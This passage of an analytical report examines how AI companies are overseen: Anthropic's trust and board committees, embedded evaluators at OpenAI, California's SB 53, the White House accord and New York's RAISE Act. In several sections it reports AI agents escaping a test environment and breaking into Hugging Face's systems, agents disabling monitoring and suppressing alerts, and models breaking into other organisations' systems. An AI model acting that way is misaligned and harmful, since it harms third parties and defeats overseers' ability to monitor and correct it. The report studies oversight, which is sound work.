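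Employees' special votes come from Class E shares, which Anthropic allocates almost entirely by how much stock each employee has pledged to charity. People who have given away their stock have less to gain from a profitable launch, but they may still admire the founders or believe the model they built is safe. In 2023, OpenAI's employees helped reverse their board's decision by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees may be able to help reverse a board decision by voting.

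Anthropic and groups of large, long-standing shareholders can go to court to enforce the trust agreement, but Morley and colleagues mention nobody who could do so on the public's behalf. At OpenAI, California's attorney general can go to court for the public.

### If the trustees thought a release was unsafe

In a hypothetical example, Anthropic plans to release a model in two weeks, and the trustees think its safeguards against helping hackers are too weak. They can't veto the release, so they would have to work through the board. The times below are rough guesses.

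| Step | What could go wrong | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The trustees ask Anthropic for the test results | The company may withhold some material, such as confidential customer information | A few days |
| 2. They urge the chief executive to wait | He may disagree | A day or two |
| 3. They ask the directors they elected to call a vote on stopping the release | The directors must use their own judgement, and must also consider shareholders' interests | A few days |
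| 4. They remove the directors who refuse and elect others | Suitable people may not want to join in the middle of a fight | Weeks, unless candidates are ready |
| 5. The new directors examine the evidence and order a halt | They may agree with the old ones | A week or more |

If the directors agreed at the third step, the trustees could stop the release with several days to spare. If the trustees had to replace directors, the model would probably be on sale before the new board met. The new board could still withdraw the model, because Anthropic's customers use it over the internet, but could not undo any attacks that had already happened.

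The trustees might not hear about the release in time. Under the 2023 terms, Anthropic must notify them of certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business, but launching another model might not count. An IRB is in a much stronger position because a study cannot start until the IRB approves it, whereas Anthropic can release a model while the trustees are still deciding.

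The trustees also cannot dismiss a chief executive who ignores them. An Anthropic spokesperson said so in TheWrap's 2023 article *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, and NDTV Profit found no such power in the prospectus. Only the board could dismiss him. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she could imagine something like Sam Altman's dismissal happening at Anthropic.

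After that, the founders could ask employees to help them overrule the trustees. A formal vote at a public company usually takes weeks, so the trustees might get their way on one model and then lose the power to object to the next. They would have good reason to save a confrontation for something worse than doubtful safeguards. Anthropic seems to have intended this, since it said in a 2023 statement that it expected the trust to deal mainly with extreme events and long-range issues.

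The trustees would be much more effective if they kept a list of people willing to serve as directors at short notice, employed their own technical adviser, and asked Anthropic to tell them about every major release a month ahead.

### The safety and risk committee

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members in October were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, who worked in the first Trump White House, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. The report doesn't mention any power to stop a release. Unless the full board has given them that power, the two would have to persuade enough other directors. A contract and an agreement with California's attorney general give OpenAI's committee a firmer basis for its power to halt a release.

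Narasimhan brings useful experience. A drug company needs an ethics committee's approval before testing a new medicine on people, so he is used to working under other people's vetoes. But running Novartis is a full-time job, and two part-time directors cannot examine many models closely.

Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust can elect most of its directors, and such companies do not need an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. The trust still chooses the directors it is entitled to elect, but Amodei, a senior executive, can influence who else joins the board that supervises her.

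### Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, is an ordinary for-profit corporation. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together control just over half of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 60% of the votes at Meta through similar shares. SpaceX absorbed xAI, the developer of Grok, in February 2026. According to The Straits Times, SpaceX's share sale later that year concentrated power with Elon Musk.

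Alphabet's audit and compliance committee and Meta's audit and risk oversight committee oversee their companies' major risks. They have to divide their time between AI and accounts, privacy, cybersecurity and lawsuits. Unlike OpenAI's safety committee, neither exists mainly to decide whether a model is safe.

Suppose one of these boards nevertheless gave a committee the power to halt a release. At Meta, Zuckerberg would at first have to obey the committee, because he is the chief executive and the board supervises him. But he could use his votes to replace the committee's members at the next election of directors, if not before, and they would know this when deciding whether to halt a release. The same problem would arise at SpaceX, where Musk is also both chief executive and dominant shareholder.

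Alphabet's committee would have a somewhat better chance, because the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is not a founder. It could prevail over him as long as the founders, Page and Brin, supported it or stayed out of the dispute.

Outside shareholders are unlikely to change a controlling owner's mind. For years, Meta resisted activists' attempts to raise children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026, it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over the issue. An overseer at Meta cannot outvote Zuckerberg, but can embarrass him by resigning.

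Anthropic's trust improves on this arrangement. Even together, Amodei and the other six founders cannot remove the directors who might vote to stop him without changing the trust's powers.

### Does the structure change what companies do?

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, attempts to answer this question most directly. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic make similar promises to benefit humanity but have very different legal structures. Lévesque concludes that all three favour their financial interests when profit and mission conflict, which suggests that legal structure matters little. She attributes the companies' similar behaviour largely to the cost of building AI, which forces them to keep raising money.

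Anthropic's finances show how strong that pressure can be. It has agreed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, and it cannot cancel most of those contracts, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that thezvi quotes. A long halt to its best models would leave it with the bills and much less income. But Anthropic had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, so it could easily afford to delay one model for a month.

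Three companies are too few to show that structure makes no difference. They compete for the same customers and investors, so they might behave alike even if their structures encouraged different behavior. It is also too early to judge the trust. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause in February 2026, two months before the trust's appointees became a majority of the board. OpenAI's structure has had some effect, since its safety committee has formally asked for two delays. Lévesque is probably right that structure rarely overrides a strong commercial interest, but it may still matter in smaller disputes.

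thezvi complains that in its prospectus, Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A broader objection is that Anthropic warns about the dangers of advanced AI while racing to build AI that can improve itself.

Anthropic is open about trying to build self-improving AI. According to thezvi, the company describes such AI in its prospectus as the core of its business plan and warns that without it, the company will lose to its rivals. Anthropic is willing to have outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its competitors do, but it will slow down only if the whole industry does. It argues, as it did when it set up the trust, that it cannot do effective safety research or influence its competitors unless it builds leading models itself.

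The disagreement is therefore about whether Anthropic's presence at the front makes the race safer or only faster. Anthropic's structure cannot settle this, because the trustees must pursue the company's own mission, and a trustee who accepts the company's argument could approve of the race in good conscience.

*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) studies OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and proposes changing corporate law so that every AI startup must have a safety committee on its board. A company could not abolish a legally required committee when it became inconvenient, as it could a voluntary one. But OpenAI and Anthropic already have such committees, and a rule for startups would miss Alphabet and Meta, where the founders' control is well established. The requirement would do little at any company with a controlling owner unless the law also stopped that owner from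 replacing the committee's members after they refused to approve a release.

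## How does an oversight body learn what it needs to know?

Even if nobody could replace its members, a safety committee would get most of its facts from management. IRBs have a similar problem, because they read the researcher's own plan and usually hear about injuries only if the researcher reports them. Both can question what is in the documents they receive, but they may never think to ask about what is missing.

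An oversight body can also learn from outsiders who examine a company's models and records or check the company's report on its risks, and from employees who speak up. Companies still have a lot of control, since they decide what outsiders see and can dismiss employees.

### Evaluators inside the company

Until recently, external evaluators often tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests models for deceptive behaviour and wants to do this earlier testing itself, so it has an interest in the argument. Even so, a test before release can't catch a problem in a model that nobody plans to release.

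Testing late can also leave too little time to check the final version of a model. In April 2026 OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards, but the British government's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

An embedded evaluator works on the company's premises and can use some of its internal systems. OpenAI tried this between July 21 and August 11, 2026, when METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine the software that monitors OpenAI's AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report,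 and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced agreements with four organizations.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports, after redactions |
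| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards | Versions of the model saved during that run, with transcripts and monitoring records | Findings from that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one used only inside OpenAI | A report after redactions, with no results on internal-only models |
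| Goodfire | What happens inside models as they train | Its researchers analyse the models with Goodfire's own software | General lessons and findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI sets detailed restrictions on what Apollo can learn and publish. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property, but not merely because the material is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest people. If an engineer told Apollo that somebody had turned off a monitoring system for a week, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently, under terms that thezvi quotes. If OpenAI refused to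 confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how that limited its conclusions.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has an arrangement that should help OpenAI's safety committee more directly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that the committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings and that Transluce can bring disputes and concerns to it. The committee will therefore hear from someone other than management. The public will learn less, because Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, such as the most capable model in the Hugging Face incident.

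### What employee-like access would mean

These agreements give outsiders much less access than Sam Altman had promised. Anthropic had pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and on September 12 Altman committed OpenAI to doing the same. Ten days later, OpenAI said outsiders would be able to assess models during training, but it named no partner and set no access terms (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*).

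An employee can ask a colleague what went wrong, or search old messages to see who was worried about it. According to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, none of the four assessors under the November agreements can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She told NPR that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). The exact number is uncertain because OpenAI's announcement promised discussions with researchers in more cases. But Transluce also states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

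Access to teams' internal messages could matter a great deal. Before the Hugging Face incident, one OpenAI team noticed warning signs that the leaders handling a related outage did not understand. An evaluator who could read both teams' messages might have made the connection, but one who could see only a single approved training run probably would not have.

OpenAI told NPR in reply that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. AI companies also worry that evaluators could take secrets to rivals. That is a good reason to make evaluators work on company devices that never leave the building, and to let the company redact trade secrets before publication. It is a weaker reason to stop evaluators from reading messages that ordinary employees can read, since the company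 could bind them to the same confidentiality rules as employees.

METR had also asked for more, proposing in October that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI.) thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, but he still welcomes the agreements as a first step by credible evaluators.

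The dispute became public within three weeks. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote in early December that OpenAI was treating one part of a model's training as the scope of the whole assessment. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access, which included OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026).

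Without such an example, outsiders cannot judge how unreasonable OpenAI has been. But if Meinke's description is right, Apollo can't do the job OpenAI announced. Apollo is supposed to check, among other things, the claim that models have not tried to undermine their developers during internal use, and records of a single training stage cannot establish that. Researchers at Nightingale expect Apollo to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had described Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly as essential. That right lets Apollo tell the public when it has been denied access, though it can't secure the access itself.

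Even with full access, an oversight body would need enough time to use it. The METR and Redwood researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgement than human researchers.

Anthropic has also opened some of its records to METR. In September it announced that METR would spend eight weeks investigating four incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into other organizations' systems, with the possibility of further work. METR separately spent months studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. However, thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's disclosure that Anthropic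 had redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment of evidence they cannot see.

### Checking a company's own risk report

A reviewer can also start from the company's argument that its models are safe and look for weaknesses in it. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report. In one part, Anthropic argued that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend.

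METR published its review of that part on October 20. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of their safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarized the review as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low. That is accurate, but the reason for the low risk is more important than the rating. METR's conclusion resembles a judgement that a drug trial is safe because the dose is tiny. It offers little reassurance about a larger dose, and AI companies release more capable models every few months.

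METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If METR is right, people who read only the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much. The examples did not change METR's overall view that the risk was low, but they gave it less reason to rely on Anthropic to notice if the risk rose.

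Reviewers can help by saying whether redactions affected their conclusions, even if they cannot reveal what was redacted. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opened with a statement that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. An overseer then knows whether to ask for the full version.

This kind of review is cheaper than an embedded evaluation and probably easier for companies to accept. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes how METR examined an earlier Anthropic report on automated research by reading non-public material and getting answers to more than two dozen questions. But the reviewer still depends on the company's answers and starts with the risks the company chose to write about. Such a review might have found nothing wrong with the Hugging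 Face tests, because the managers who would have answered the questions did not understand the problem.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can tell an overseer about things no evaluator knew to look for. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood's inquiry.

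Their accounts differ sharply from OpenAI's in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and gave him no details and nothing in writing. Wang said OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it.

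OpenAI said that all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a memo to staff, an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

The three sent a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership and published it. They urged the company to keep working with outside researchers, preserve people's ability to monitor what models do, and allow open discussion between its safety staff and outsiders. They also warned that the dismissals were frightening their former colleagues. OpenAI replied that it strongly agreed with their recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluation.

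Too little evidence is public to tell who is right about the dismissals. A company must be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and it may have good reasons not to discuss the details in public. But the dismissals could silence other employees even if OpenAI was justified. If employees don't know what their colleagues did wrong, their safest course is to tell evaluators as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce this problem by publishing clear rules on what its staff may tell an approved assessor, and by letting someone outside management, such as the safety committee, review any dismissal that involves an assessor.

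Some employees resign and then speak publicly. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with each major launch, did this in 2026. thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes his view that AI companies are not nearly careful enough and that new rules will not suffice unless the companies' culture changes. A resignation can draw attention to a problem, but it also removes someone who could have told the overseers about later problems.

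### What California's whistleblower law protects

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has protected some AI company employees who report dangers. The protection covers employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not retaliate against them for certain reports or use a contract to forbid those reports.

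The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, such as an incident that could kill more than 50 people. A company breaks the Act if, for example, it fails to follow the safety framework that the Act requires. At OpenAI, that document is the Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI). An employee who reported a breach of only the older Preparedness Framework, such as a failure to observe its automatic halt, might therefore have a weaker claim to protection.

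The Act protects reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, the employee's superiors, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem. It does not list journalists or outside evaluators. An OpenAI researcher who told the attorney general that a dangerous test was out of control would be protected, but one who told only the evaluator METR might not be. This gap is odd now that companies are inviting evaluators in to look for such problems.

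Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. They must send the person who made a report monthly updates. They must also brief officers and directors on reports and responses at least once a quarter, excluding any officer or director whom a report accuses. This should get bad news to the board even when managers would rather withhold it. But three months is a long time in AI development. OpenAI's agents escaped, broke into Hugging Face's systems and were discovered in less than three months.

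An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that a protected report contributed to the punishment, the company must meet a demanding standard: it must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. The three dismissed researchers might benefit from this rule if they had reported a covered danger to their superiors, but their public accounts mostly concern their contact with METR and, in Wang's case, an email inbox.

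### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

An evaluator's independence depends on who can choose, pay and dismiss it, just as an IRB's does. OpenAI chose all four of its assessors. Transluce can send only staff whom OpenAI approves, and OpenAI can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable, but OpenAI could also use it to exclude a harsh critic.

Transluce and its staff are taking no money from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI is paying for the computing. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI reported that it had sometimes paid private consultants for evaluations but had never made payment depend on the findings. Refusing payment removes one reason to please the company, but an evaluator still has another because it needs the company's permission to come back. Transluce hopes to return for a longer assessment in early 2027, and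 it will have to finish a report on OpenAI's tests before then.

Goodfire's position is more awkward because its researchers will help OpenAI debug and improve its models as well as study them. This work may make the models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to an audit. According to a report cited by thezvi, OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire reportedly declined.

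Personal connections can also affect independence. *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile opinion article in The Blaze, objects that METR grew out of an organization led by Paul Christiano, a former housemate and colleague of Anthropic's chief executive. Much of the article attacks METR's supposed ideology, and METR's October review did not favour Anthropic. Still, few people have the skills to evaluate advanced AI, and many of them know one another. Christiano now sits on the OpenAI committee that will receive Transluce's findings. Evaluators should disclose such ties, but excluding everyone who has them would leave very few evaluators.

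The company's power over publication has varied. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about it, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top of the post. The November terms improve on this by giving Transluce editorial control, apart from redactions and the ban on discussing internal-only models.

Auditors also need a standard to check against, and AI companies have written much of the early guidance. OpenAI published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) in May. In September it set out four areas it wanted outsiders to assess and seven principles for their work, including time for the company to fix problems before publication (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Delaying publication for repairs is sensible when a report could help attackers. But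 a company that chooses what outsiders assess can leave out areas where it would fail. Transluce will describe its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which should make evaluations easier to compare, though such descriptions don't establish how safe a model must be to pass.

The White House accord of September 2026 calls for outside auditors or evaluators but does not define who qualifies. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues for minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, independent checks on the quality of audits and, where appropriate, accreditation. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and could gain customers if buyers or regulators required accreditation. Her warning about a firm that audits safety controls it helped to design is still sound. But accreditation would be useful only if the accreditor examined auditors' work, unlike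 the officials who registered the GAO's fake review board.

Financial auditing offers a better model for choosing auditors. At companies listed on American stock exchanges, a committee of independent directors, rather than management, must appoint the outside auditor, set its pay and oversee its work. The company still pays the auditor, but the executives whose accounts are being examined cannot hire a friendlier firm. OpenAI's safety committee could do the same for AI evaluators, paying them with the nonprofit's money and setting the scope of their work itself. An evaluator that wanted to read the Slack messages would then ask the committee instead of the managers who wrote them.

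## What do laws and government agreements require?

No American law or agreement lets anyone outside an AI company veto the release of a general-purpose model. The American measures mostly leave companies to design their own oversight and report on it. The European Commission can order a model off the market but does not approve models before release. China's rules come closest to the system for research on people. Some AI companies there must have an ethics committee that can refuse a project, and experts chosen by the authorities must re-examine the most sensitive projects.

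### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Infosecurity Magazine describes the four layers of control that each company promised to set up:

1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release;
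2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
3. an external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls independently;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

This resembles the three lines of defence that banks use, with directors above them. The companies also promised to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). That promise would have covered the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

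The fourth layer is vaguer. A committee that must "ensure" repairs presumably needs some power over management, but National Law Review notes that the accord does not specify what the committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. OpenAI could keep its promise with its safety committee, which can already halt a release under the company's agreement with California. Meta could perhaps keep the same promise, with very different results, by nominating its existing audit and risk committee, whose members Mark Zuckerberg can replace.

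The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". It contains no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of checking compliance. It does not specify whether anyone will publish the audits. Some large developers are not part of it. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

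The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on December 3. SpaceX attended in place of xAI, which it now owns. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
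| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

A company can meet the second deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on December 31, since there is no date by which the auditor must finish. The last commitment, which concerns the committee of directors who are supposed to supervise everything else, is weaker still. It is the only one without a firm date, because the White House statement, quoted in CNA (2026), says only that the companies "will aim" to have the committee meet.

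A broken promise could still have legal consequences. Consumer protection law generally forbids misleading claims, including claims about steps a company was not required to take. California's lawsuit against OpenAI rests partly on safety statements that the attorney general considers deceptive. If a company falsely claimed to be following the accord and this was discovered, a state could try the same argument. The accord also says that it may make sense to turn its commitments into law over time.

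### California's SB 53

SB 53 protects some whistleblowers and sets rules for developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its strictest rules apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework. If they materially change it, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

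The framework must cover ten subjects, according to AGORA's online copy of the Act, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). One is how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. Another is the "internal governance practices" it uses to make sure staff follow the framework. The Act does not specify those practices or require a safety committee or a named risk officer, so a company could probably comply by explaining that its chief executive makes every decision.

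A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments by the time it releases a model. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. The office can read these summaries, but the Act gives it no power to delay a release. The public cannot obtain the internal-use summaries through a records request.

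The reasoning behind this approach is that companies know the technology best, so they should design their own precautions while the state checks their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, defends the approach as a way to gather evidence, because legislators who act too early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting leaves people exposed. The report also concludes that California needs better ways to evaluate models and must ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. One co-author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, is now an Anthropic trustee.

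Because a company must comply with its own framework, each extra promise creates another way to break the law, so its lawyers will prefer a vague framework to a strict one. OpenAI's newer framework, for instance, has no automatic halt to development.

The penalties are also small. A court can impose at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The Act does not expressly let a judge stop a release.

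### Why the Hugging Face incident did not count

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), state officials decided that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the reporting threshold.

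The definition explains why. Four kinds of event count:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result;
- a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage, actually causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and a person dies or suffers injury;
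- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers, but nobody was hurt and the damage was evidently far below $1 billion. The fourth category might cover other incidents. The Associated Press's report on California's lawsuit mentions OpenAI's disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Whether OpenAI should have reported this to California would depend on whether the agents used deception and how much danger it revealed.

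Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks the governor should have signed his broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. OpenAI opposed that bill but now wants SB 53 strengthened. In August 2026 it asked California to require monitoring of models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That amendment would cover incidents much like the Hugging Face one, but it would not give anyone outside the company the power to stop a test.

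### Did OpenAI break SB 53?

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the Act at least three times. In its newer framework, OpenAI promises to give each new model a risk tier from one to three for each of four dangers, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in the documents OpenAI published with the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

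OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had tested the models under its older Preparedness Framework, and said the newer document explains how those practices meet particular legal requirements.

That is a reasonable answer for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, which both frameworks cover. It is much less convincing for loss of control, which the older framework does not assess separately. If OpenAI did not assign a tier for loss of control, it seems to have broken its own framework. If it did assign one, the Act required it to publish a summary of the assessment and the result. OpenAI might argue that other tests it published amount to such an assessment, but a reader would struggle to tell which ones.

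The breach, if it was one, would be more serious than a paperwork error. There was a loss of control in July, and a published assessment would have shown whether OpenAI thought the danger had grown by the time it released Astra.

California does not appear to have sought a penalty under SB 53. If each release counted as a single violation, the state could collect at most $3 million for all three. Attorney General Rob Bonta has instead investigated OpenAI's security incidents more broadly. He subpoenaed the company around the start of October, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued in November.

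The suit's unfair competition and public nuisance claims let Bonta ask a judge to change how OpenAI works, which SB 53 does not expressly allow. He argues that the July attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He is also seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation proved at trial, IBTimes UK reports. A defendant would owe $1 million, the largest single penalty under SB 53, only after 400 violations, so the size of the penalty depends heavily on how the court counts them.

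If Bonta wins, a judge could supervise OpenAI's testing more closely than any official can under SB 53. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and a judge is poorly placed to decide which safeguards an AI laboratory needs.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text on March 27, 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Like California's law, the act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and it uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue.

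New York's law differs mainly in the state's role. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. A new office called DIGIT, part of the state's financial regulator, will receive the reports and can write rules, so New York may be able to tighten some requirements without passing another law. Large developers must register with the office. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that they must also send it summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use every three months. The attorney general set up an AI enforcement unit in November and can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

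New York is also trying to build its own expertise. A new centre at Binghamton University, a state university, will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The centre has $55 million in donations and capital. A state-backed evaluator doesn't depend on AI companies for contracts, but it will still need their cooperation to see models before release.

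New York's final RAISE Act creates no veto. An earlier version would have required each company to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, and to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. Lawmakers seem to have dropped both requirements when they brought the text closer to California's. Uniform rules are easier for companies to follow, but to get them New York gave up the requirement to designate senior personnel, which would have moved its law toward executive accountability.

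According to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026), Hochul said in September that the state was also considering "kill switches", emergency mechanisms to isolate or shut down an advanced model that is out of control. A kill switch would help only if someone had the authority to use it and knew when to. In July, OpenAI's agents went undetected for long enough that a switch might not have been used.

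Illinois's law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It includes independent audits of whether companies comply with safety requirements, a provision that New York dropped.

All three state laws face some risk from the federal government. In December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a lighter national standard. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress could override one, and SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

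### The EU's code of practice

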